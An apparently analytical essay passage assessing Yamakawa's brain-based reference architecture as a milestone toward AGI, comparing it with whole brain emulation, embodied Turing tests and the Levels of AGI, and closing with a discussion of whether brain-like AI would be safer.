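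The team also uses language models on the component diagrams. In its 2023 report, the team said it had done the preparatory work for using models to check the computations in an HCD and automate parts of its design. In the 2024 version of the manual, a language model assesses the designer's reasoning, such as whether the smaller functions together perform the larger one. This could catch a faulty design, but it can't show that the brain uses the design, especially since the model was probably trained on the same brain literature that the designer relied on.

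### Copying the neurons instead

Researchers attempting whole brain emulation would instead copy a brain's neurons and the synapses that connect them. They wouldn't need to know what any region computes, but they would need far more measurements than Yamakawa does. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) concludes that neuroscientists are collecting enough data to emulate brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of fruit flies and young zebrafish. But nobody had yet individually recorded at least 95% of the neurons in any animal's brain. Its launch post, *the state of brain emulation report 2025 launched* (2025), adds that hormones and other chemicals that alter how neurons behave are even harder to record.

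Wiring diagrams have advanced faster. Carboncopies, an organisation that works towards brain emulation, says that complete diagrams now exist for the fruit fly and the zebrafish, and that the main difficulty is now building working models from the data and checking them. Computers can also run much larger simulations than before. Brain/MINDS's *Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation Composed of 9 Million Biophysical Neurons* (December 2025) reported a simulation of the entire mouse cortex, with 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. A human brain has almost 10,000 times as many neurons as the 9 million in that simulation.

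A large simulation doesn't necessarily do what a brain does. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) looks back at the Human Brain Project, a ten-year, billion-euro European project that initially aimed to simulate rodent and human brains. He thinks it relied too heavily on computing, since many of the tools for measuring the necessary details didn't exist. He also quotes the neuroscientist Matteo Carandini, who warned in 2014 that putting all those details into a huge simulation was unlikely to reveal what the brain computes. This supports Yamakawa's decision to work at a coarser level. But an emulation could be intelligent even if nobody understood it, whereas Yamakawa's software will work only if the designers' hypotheses are good enough.

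### A brain from several species

A BRA for human-like intelligence should ideally describe a human brain. In practice, Yamakawa uses mainly human data for the neocortex and often relies on rodents and other primates for the rest, because researchers can study their brains in more detail. He calls the resulting mixture "chimeric". For example, if a region of a mouse brain has 20,000 neurons and 15% of them project to a second region, he can estimate that 3,000 fibres run from the first to the second. This method requires a count of the neurons in each region, and nobody had comprehensive counts for the human brain when he wrote in 2021.

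Mammals' brains have much in common, so a design that mixes parts from different species may be close enough, and an engineer doesn't need an exact model of a human brain. But the main reason to copy the brain is that it is known to work, and no animal has ever had this combination of parts. A human neocortex may need a different kind of hippocampus from a mouse's. Better measurements of human brains could supply the missing data, and the team has already been estimating how the areas of the human neocortex connect.

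### Many diagrams for one anatomy

The bigger problem is that the same wiring can support different computations. Yamauchi and colleagues list several rival theories of the cortical layers, including predictive coding, in which the brain mainly passes on the errors in its predictions. They also created a second component diagram that explains how the same layers make decisions. The cortex may well do both, but the anatomy alone doesn't show which accounts are true.

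The anatomical data also leave designers a lot of freedom. Yamauchi and colleagues used only connections that earlier researchers had verified, but they chose the ones their computation needed, and they warn that data on connections to inhibitory neurons are incomplete. If researchers know only that one large region connects to another, the manual also allows the designer to assume a connection between particular populations inside them. With five populations in each region, there are 25 possible connections and the data don't show which are real, so the anatomy constrains the design much less than the diagram suggests.

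Yamakawa accepts contradictory diagrams into the database as long as each meets the inspection criteria, because choosing too early could exclude the right one. That is sensible, but it means the BRA narrows the search less. If each of 30 regions had three plausible diagrams, there would be about 206 trillion ways to combine them.

Many of those combinations would fail, because each part has to send its neighbours something they can use. The title of a 2022 talk by Yamakawa's team, "The great crossword", suggests how the method might overcome this problem. In a crossword, an answer can fit its own clue but conflict with the words that cross it. Similarly, if the designers specify exactly what each brain region sends and receives, a mistake in one diagram should cause conflicts with others. The database would have to cover many connected regions before this helped much, so it is hard to judge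 the method from the few finished so far.

### Fidelity without ability

Software could match the brain on the first three tests of fidelity and still be bad at solving problems. A BIF describes which populations are connected, but it doesn't specify how the connections should change with experience or what experience the system needs. A newborn's brain already has most of the large pathways of an adult's, but it can do very little.

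Yamakawa includes performance among his four tests, but calling all four "fidelity" hides a possible conflict between them. Suppose one version of the hippocampus reproduces the timing of real neurons well but finds its way only 60% of the time, while another has less realistic timing and succeeds 95% of the time. Developers who merged the two by keeping the more faithful part could end up with a worse system. Yamakawa expects anything still missing to become clear once all the parts seem to work together. That is possible, but a system with hundreds of interacting parts could fail for many reasons, and finding the actual cause might be as hard as designing the system was.

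Another Japanese project, the national "digital brain" programme, has already relaxed its original goal of combining anatomical and physiological data into a mathematical model. MEXT's *脳科学作業部会からの報告事項* (2026), a report to a committee of Japan's science ministry, says that researchers found they could design models that help predict brain function without basing them on such data. This shows that not every useful model of the brain has to be anatomically faithful, but it doesn't refute Yamakawa, because predicting what a brain does is easier than doing it.

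To test directly whether the anatomy helps, Yamakawa's team could build one version of a system from the BRA and another with the same parts connected in a way no brain uses, then train both equally and compare what they can do. Simulated lesions can't replace this experiment, because removing an important part would harm almost any system, brain-like or not.

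## Whether a brain-like system is a reasonable milestone

Even if that experiment showed that brain anatomy gives software no advantage, a brain-like system could still be a useful milestone. A good milestone meets four conditions: it lies on a route developers are likely to take, people can tell when someone has reached it, reaching it shows roughly how much work remains, and researchers accept it in advance. The halfway point in sequencing the human genome met all four, because anyone could count the letters and see that about half were left, but nobody has a comparable count for AGI.

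A system can be "brain-like" in its structure or in its abilities, and it can have one without the other. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) makes this point about human-like processes and human-level performance. Yamakawa's milestone is a system with a brain-like structure, and he hopes the abilities will follow.

### Structure as a sign of progress

Most developers are not working toward a brain-like architecture. The most capable systems of 2026 are transformers, and their makers improve them with more computing power, better data and further training. The brain-like route is more useful as a fallback in case progress in machine learning slows. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that whole brain emulation is still worth tracking because it faces different obstacles from machine learning, so a slowdown in one might not affect the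 other in the same way. Yamakawa's approach also faces different obstacles, as it is limited more by a shortage of anatomical data than by a shortage of chips. Overmann expects biological plausibility to help AI overcome the limits of scaling, because evolution optimised brains for energy efficiency and continuous learning, which today's systems lack.

Even people who want to learn from the brain disagree about how much of it to copy. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) describes an argument that the brain is needlessly complex and that developers should imitate only high-level functions such as reasoning. The reply is that developers have to start from lower-level structures, because observing high-level functions and building them directly is unrealistic. If the first view is right, developers can skip Yamakawa's milestone.

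Deciding when a program's parts are enough like the brain is much harder than checking that it has a part for every brain region. Yamakawa's tests of fidelity measure degrees of likeness. They also compare the software with a reference architecture that changes as neuroscience advances and can contain contradictory diagrams of the same region. Two teams could therefore build systems that work in incompatible ways and both claim to have reached the milestone.

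*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a clearer pass mark. A model passes if its behaviour and internal activity differ from an animal's no more than individual animals differ from one another. For example, if one monkey's neurons predict 60% of the variation in another's, a network that also predicts 60% does as well as another monkey. The threshold is sensible, but researchers would also have to test how well the monkey's neurons predict the network's features. Macaque experiments by Muzellec, Kar and colleagues showed that a network can predict a monkey's neurons well and still have many features that those neurons can't predict.

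The structural milestone is weakest as a measure of how much work remains. If a system with a part for every brain region learned badly, the remaining work might take a month or several decades, depending on the cause. If the system learned as well as a person, it would already be an AGI.

A copy of a smaller brain would be more informative. A mouse's brain has about 71 million neurons and a human's about 86 billion, roughly 1,200 times as many. If software with a mouse's architecture could do what a mouse does, researchers would know that their diagrams and learning rules worked together. They would still have to enlarge the system and add whatever human brains have that mouse brains lack. Yamakawa's mixture of species can't be tested this way, because no living animal has such a brain to compare it with.

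### Whether anyone has agreed

Yamakawa cites two works when he writes that a brain-like architecture could be an "agreed-upon" milestone. One is a paper by Hassabis and colleagues, who recommend the brain as a source of ideas but don't propose a brain-like system as a milestone.

The other work is a 2010 survey by Ben Goertzel and colleagues of biologically inspired cognitive architectures, which are designs for a whole mind based partly on living ones. It covers programs that manipulate symbols, networks that learn, robots that develop somewhat like infants, and hybrids of these. Goertzel and colleagues match parts of the designs to brain regions, but conclude that it was too early to tell whether copying the brain's architecture would be enough to reproduce roughly what the brain does. The survey is evidence that many people were building brain-inspired systems, but not that they had agreed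 to treat one as a milestone.

Goertzel also took part in an attempt to agree on milestones at a workshop in Tennessee in October 2009. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, report that the group began without a well-defined starting point or an agreed target. The group eventually used human child development as its map and placed seven test scenarios on it. In one, a system has to learn video games that its developers have never seen. In another, a robot attends preschool. In a third, which Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested, a robot enters a stranger's house, finds the kitchen and makes coffee.

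None of these scenarios requires a brain-like design. Adams and colleagues decided not to put abilities in a fixed order, because research groups pursued the same ones in radically different orders. Groups working on robots or deep learning often started with perception and movement, while those using logic started with language and inference. A fixed order would have favoured one approach over another, and a milestone that prescribes the architecture would do so much more strongly.

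Adams and colleagues suggest a rough way to judge progress, based on 14 areas of competence such as memory, planning and social interaction. They would consider good results on tasks covering a quarter of the areas, in several scenarios, interesting progress. Half would be very substantial progress, and 90% would mean that the developers were close to AGI. They admit that this isn't a rigorous measure and that their list of areas is probably neither necessary nor sufficient. The last few areas might also be the hardest, and a system that had mastered 13 areas but couldn't learn would still be a long way from AGI.

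### What researchers expected to work

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 on which approaches might contribute most to a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied, and they could choose as many approaches as they liked.

| Approach | Share who chose it |
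|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs for a whole mind (cognitive architectures) | 42.0% |
| Procedures that neuroscientists discover in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large collections of data | 35.5% |
| Systems with a body | 34.9% |
| Emulating a whole brain | 29.0% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |

Many respondents chose learning from brains and minds, but each respondent chose between four and five options on average, so the figures aren't evidence of a shared plan. Today's language models came from combining neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, and fewer than 40% of respondents chose each of these.

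No option described copying the brain's architecture the way Yamakawa proposes. The closest was probably whole brain emulation, which divided the respondents more than any other option. Among people who had attended conferences on AGI, 46% chose it, while none of the 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI researchers did. Some researchers in the second group may still have believed in emulation, since even if one in ten did, there would be about a 5% chance of getting 29 replies from people who didn't. But the difference is far too large to say that the two groups agreed.

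Müller and Bostrom also publish the results of a vote at a 2006 conference that marked 50 years of AI research. Participants voted on when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. Of the 110 people who answered, 40% said it would take more than 50 years and 14% said it would never happen.

A more recent survey, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), collected experts' reasons for expecting one kind of digital mind to arrive before another. Respondents noted that machine learning systems already exist, while very little is known about how to build neuromorphic ones. They didn't expect whole brain emulation soon, and thought it would probably come, if ever, in the distant future, after AGI, or both. A system could follow the brain's architecture without being neuromorphic or an emulation, so these answers don't apply exactly to Yamakawa's milestone.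 Still, one would expect the opposite answers if researchers had agreed to approach AGI by way of the brain.

### Matching an animal

Zador and colleagues propose a different kind of milestone, the embodied Turing test. In Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. In the embodied version, an artificial animal, robotic or simulated, passes if its behaviour can't be distinguished from the real animal's. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

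Zador and colleagues would start with artificial versions of simple animals and work up, through worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates. Researchers already have large collections of recordings of how some of these animals behave, so they could compare the artificial animal with the real one in detail. Zador and colleagues also expect that once a system reproduces one species faithfully, adapting it to others, perhaps even to humans, may be straightforward.

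The fruit fly is a promising candidate. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Brunton points out that neuroscientists have complete wiring diagrams of the fly's brain and of its nerve cord, which works much like a spinal cord. They can therefore connect a simulation of its neurons and synapses to a simulated body. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a different method, in which a transformer learns to predict an animal's neural activity and behaviour from earlier observations. Both systems could pass the same test, although only the first would copy the fly's wiring. Passing would therefore be a milestone in ability rather than in resemblance to a brain, though the people who proposed the test expect neuroscience to help.

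*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) adds a condition about learning. Researchers raise newly hatched chicks in controlled surroundings, so they know what each chick has seen. An artificial chick has to learn from the same experience, and it passes if it develops the same visual preferences and ability to recognise objects. A network trained on millions of labelled photographs couldn't pass this way. This seems a better measure of brain-like learning than a list of matching regions, because it checks what the learning achieves without prescribing the anatomy.

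These tests are easy to recognise as milestones, but they reward imitation. A robot squirrel that never missed a branch would fail if real squirrels sometimes miss. It is also unclear how close an animal-like system would be to an AGI, since language models learned to prove theorems before they could control a body. A developer who built a machine that matched a squirrel might be close to an AGI, or might only have improved machines' balance.

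### Levels of AGI

A milestone can also be defined without regard to how a system works. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems by how well they perform compared with people and by whether they handle a narrow or wide range of tasks.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
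| Expert | Better than about 90% of skilled adults |
| Exceptional | Better than about 99% of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Skilled" adults are those who have the relevant skill, so testers would compare a system's English essays only with those of people fluent in English. To reach a level, a general system must perform that well on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging. They thought the Competent level best matched most earlier ideas of AGI.

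Morris and colleagues explicitly reject brain-likeness as a criterion. They think the success of transformers, which don't learn as humans do, suggests that "strict brain-based processes and benchmarks are not inherently necessary for AGI". This argument was fairly weak in 2023, since by their own ratings no transformer had got beyond the lowest level of general AI. It is much stronger now that language models can do research mathematics. Morris and colleagues also don't require a body, though they allow that some routes to AGI may need one. They accept that future definitions could include measures of process if researchers get better at working out what happens inside a network.

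The levels apply to any route and give a rough idea of how much work remains, but their boundaries are vague. Suppose a system beats 95% of skilled adults on 60 tasks out of 100 and does no better than an unskilled person on the other 40. It is an Expert if "most" tasks means more than half, but only Emerging if it means three quarters. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to treating generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general". They propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied they are. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels, and that Google DeepMind, where Morris and colleagues work, keeps a role in choosing the tests. Burnell and colleagues treat the levels as a first step towards their own, more detailed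 framework.

The table compares these milestones and whole brain emulation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that emulation has clearer milestones than tests of ability do, because researchers can measure the resolution of a brain scan or the speed of a simulation.

| Milestone | On a likely route? | Easy to recognise? | Shows what remains? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
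| Brain-like architecture | Only if other methods stall | Not without an agreed pass mark | Hardly | No sign of it |
| Whole brain emulation | Probably not before AGI | Yes | Yes, once researchers know how much detail matters | By a minority |
| Embodied Turing test | Mainly for robots | Yes, one species at a time | Disputed | By some neuroscientists and AI researchers |
| Levels of AGI | On any route | Yes, once testers agree on the tasks | Roughly | In part, with objections |

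### If a system unlike a brain gets there first

In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) distinguishes two kinds of AGI. Functional AGI would reproduce what the human brain does across a wide range of tasks, at the level of a knowledgeable person. Structural AGI would reproduce the brain's structure, or an equivalent architecture, and could acquire its own knowledge and develop its abilities up to the human level. Donoso thinks functional AGI is easier to reach.

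If a transformer became a functional AGI first, a brain-like architecture would no longer be a milestone on the way to AGI. It might still be worth pursuing as a separate goal, and the new AGI could help build it. Respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds* thought that AI might speed up the arrival of both emulations and neuromorphic systems, and Yamakawa's team already uses language models to extract anatomical data.

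Donoso's definition of structural AGI combines a brain-like structure with the ability to acquire knowledge independently. That ability would still matter to developers, but a system can have either property without the other. A network unlike any brain might learn everything from its own experience, and a brain-like one might depend on text that people had written. Developers who want a machine that keeps learning can aim for that directly and test for it, without first matching the brain's anatomy.

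*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that whether AGI should include human-like processes depends on values, because calling something useful assumes an answer to "useful for whom?" The philosopher Nick Bostrom can ignore those processes because he is interested in what machines could achieve. Someone who wants to understand people has a good reason to care about them, whichever machine reaches general intelligence first.

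### Understanding, medicine and communication

A working model is a demanding test of an explanation, because a gap that is easy to miss in a written theory may stop a program from running. Hassabis and colleagues hoped that turning intelligence into an algorithm and comparing it with the brain might help explain creativity, dreams and perhaps consciousness. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020), which quotes them, also describes smaller successes. Better image networks gave neuroscientists new insights into the later stages of the visual system. The LSTM, a recurrent network that learns what to keep in its internal state and what to discard, gave them ideas for models of working memory.

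Neither success required a copy of a whole brain. But Yamakawa's software would have an advantage over the models in the debate The Transmitter reported, which predict brain activity but may not explain it. The software's parts would correspond to populations of neurons that researchers could record from or switch off, so an experiment could show which part of its explanation was wrong.

The same correspondence is useful in medicine. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons. In 2004, Michael Frank and colleagues used a model of the basal ganglia to predict that unmedicated patients would learn better from bad outcomes than from good ones, and that medication that raises dopamine would reverse this. Their experiment confirmed both predictions. A transformer might learn the same task just as well, but it would not help predict the drug's effect, because no part of it corresponds to dopamine.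 This is a strong argument for brain-like models of particular circuits. The argument for modeling a whole brain is weaker, and applies mainly to disorders that involve many regions at once.

Another reason concerns communication. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes the view that machines must think in ways that make sense to us if they are to help us. On this view, an AI should share our *umwelt*, the world as a particular kind of creature perceives it, because otherwise we couldn't understand its behaviour. The concern has some basis, since language models misread pictures in ways that people don't, and users can't easily guess when they will do so. But people already talk easily with these models, whose architecture is nothing like a brain's, because the models learned from what people wrote. Sharing our concepts therefore seems to matter more for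 communication than being built like a brain.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) had already made a similar argument for putting cognitive plausibility (agreement with how people learn and think) ahead of biological plausibility. Claims about biological plausibility usually rest on simplified assumptions about neurons, and many of the details are wrong.

Donoso proposes a way to make a model's reasoning more human without copying any anatomy. A person reads the next step in a model's reasoning while a scanner records a brain signal associated with doubt, or another model predicts that signal. Training then rewards the step according to

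score = *r* − *γB*

where *r* is how highly people rate the step, *B* is the strength of the doubt signal and *γ* is how much weight the developer gives it. A further term, left out here, keeps the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. Suppose *γ* is 0.4. A step with a rating of 0.8 and a doubt signal of 0.5 scores 0.6, while one with a rating of 0.7 and a signal of 0.1 scores 0.66. The model learns to prefer the second step, even though people rated the first more highly. The idea is still theoretical, and nobody knows how much brain data it would need.

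### Whether a brain-like system would be safer

People have long experience of human motives, so a machine with similar motives might be easier to predict and correct. An architecture with labelled parts might also be easier to inspect. If one part estimates how much reward each action will bring, an operator could watch that part to see what the machine is trying to get. But the labels in Yamakawa's diagrams are hypotheses, and a part that learns could take on functions that its label doesn't describe.

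Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks brain-like AGI has its own alignment problem, which is to make sure that its goals are ones people can accept. He divides the brain into a large system that learns during life, which includes the neocortex, and a smaller one, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies inborn drives such as hunger and the social instincts. Developers could copy the learning system and give it simple rewards of their own design. The result might be generally intelligent but lack the instincts that lead most people to care about one another. Byrnes thinks developers could build an AGI without understanding those instincts, but that understanding them would help a great deal in making one safe.

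The learning rule from the basal ganglia example works equally well whether the reward is a drop of juice, a friend's approval or a rise in a share price. Copying the rule therefore gives a machine a human way of learning what to pursue, but not human reasons for pursuing it. Human drives don't guarantee safety either, since people who have them lie, steal and start wars.

Bostrom described a related danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A full emulation of a particular person would presumably start with that person's values. But research towards emulation might first teach developers enough to build a powerful AI from pieces of the brain's design. This partial copy could be more dangerous, because it might have the brain's abilities without its values, and its makers might not understand how the pieces worked together. A full emulation's values might still change if it ran at a thousand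 times human speed or edited itself, but its makers could at least choose to emulate someone they had reason to trust.

These warnings apply mainly to the stages before Yamakawa's milestone is reached. A finished whole-brain architecture would include the regions that supply drives, and his colleague Taniguchi already wants robots that take emotion into account. But every earlier stage is a partial copy, and developers can borrow whichever diagrams are ready. If the diagrams of the cortex turn out to be good, companies will have little reason to wait for those of the hypothalamus. Yamakawa's team could reduce the risk by working early on the regions that supply drives, even though those regions may add little to what the software can do.
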